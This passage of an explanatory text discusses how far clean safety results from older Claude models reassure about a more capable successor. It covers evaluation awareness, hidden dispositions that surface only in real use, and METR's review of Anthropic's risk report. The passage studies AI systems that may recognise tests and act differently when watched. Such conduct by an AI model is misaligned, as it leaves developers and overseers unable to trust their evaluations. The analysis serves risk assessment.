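The clean results of the older models and the new one might all be wrong for the same reason, if the models have learned to recognize Anthropic's tests. With the invented numbers from the Bayesian example, three clean relatives would lower the 20% estimate to about 9% if each gave independent evidence. If all three had the same blind spot, they would count as only one, and the estimate would fall only to 15%. The report lists two related limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

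Many people have used older models for a long time on real work, which gives a hidden disposition more chances to surface than a laboratory test does. How reassuring a clean record is depends on whether anyone would have noticed the behavior, and on whether the older models had the opportunity and skill to do what the developer fears from the new one.

A successor can be more dangerous than its predecessor even when both have the same tendencies. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes the model as the best aligned Anthropic had released, and explains why it could still pose the greatest misalignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for people to follow, and its users have more reason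 to let it work without supervision.

METR's latest review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), raises the same problem for the August report. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it required no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited. That reason might not apply to a more capable successor, even one with exactly the same dispositions.
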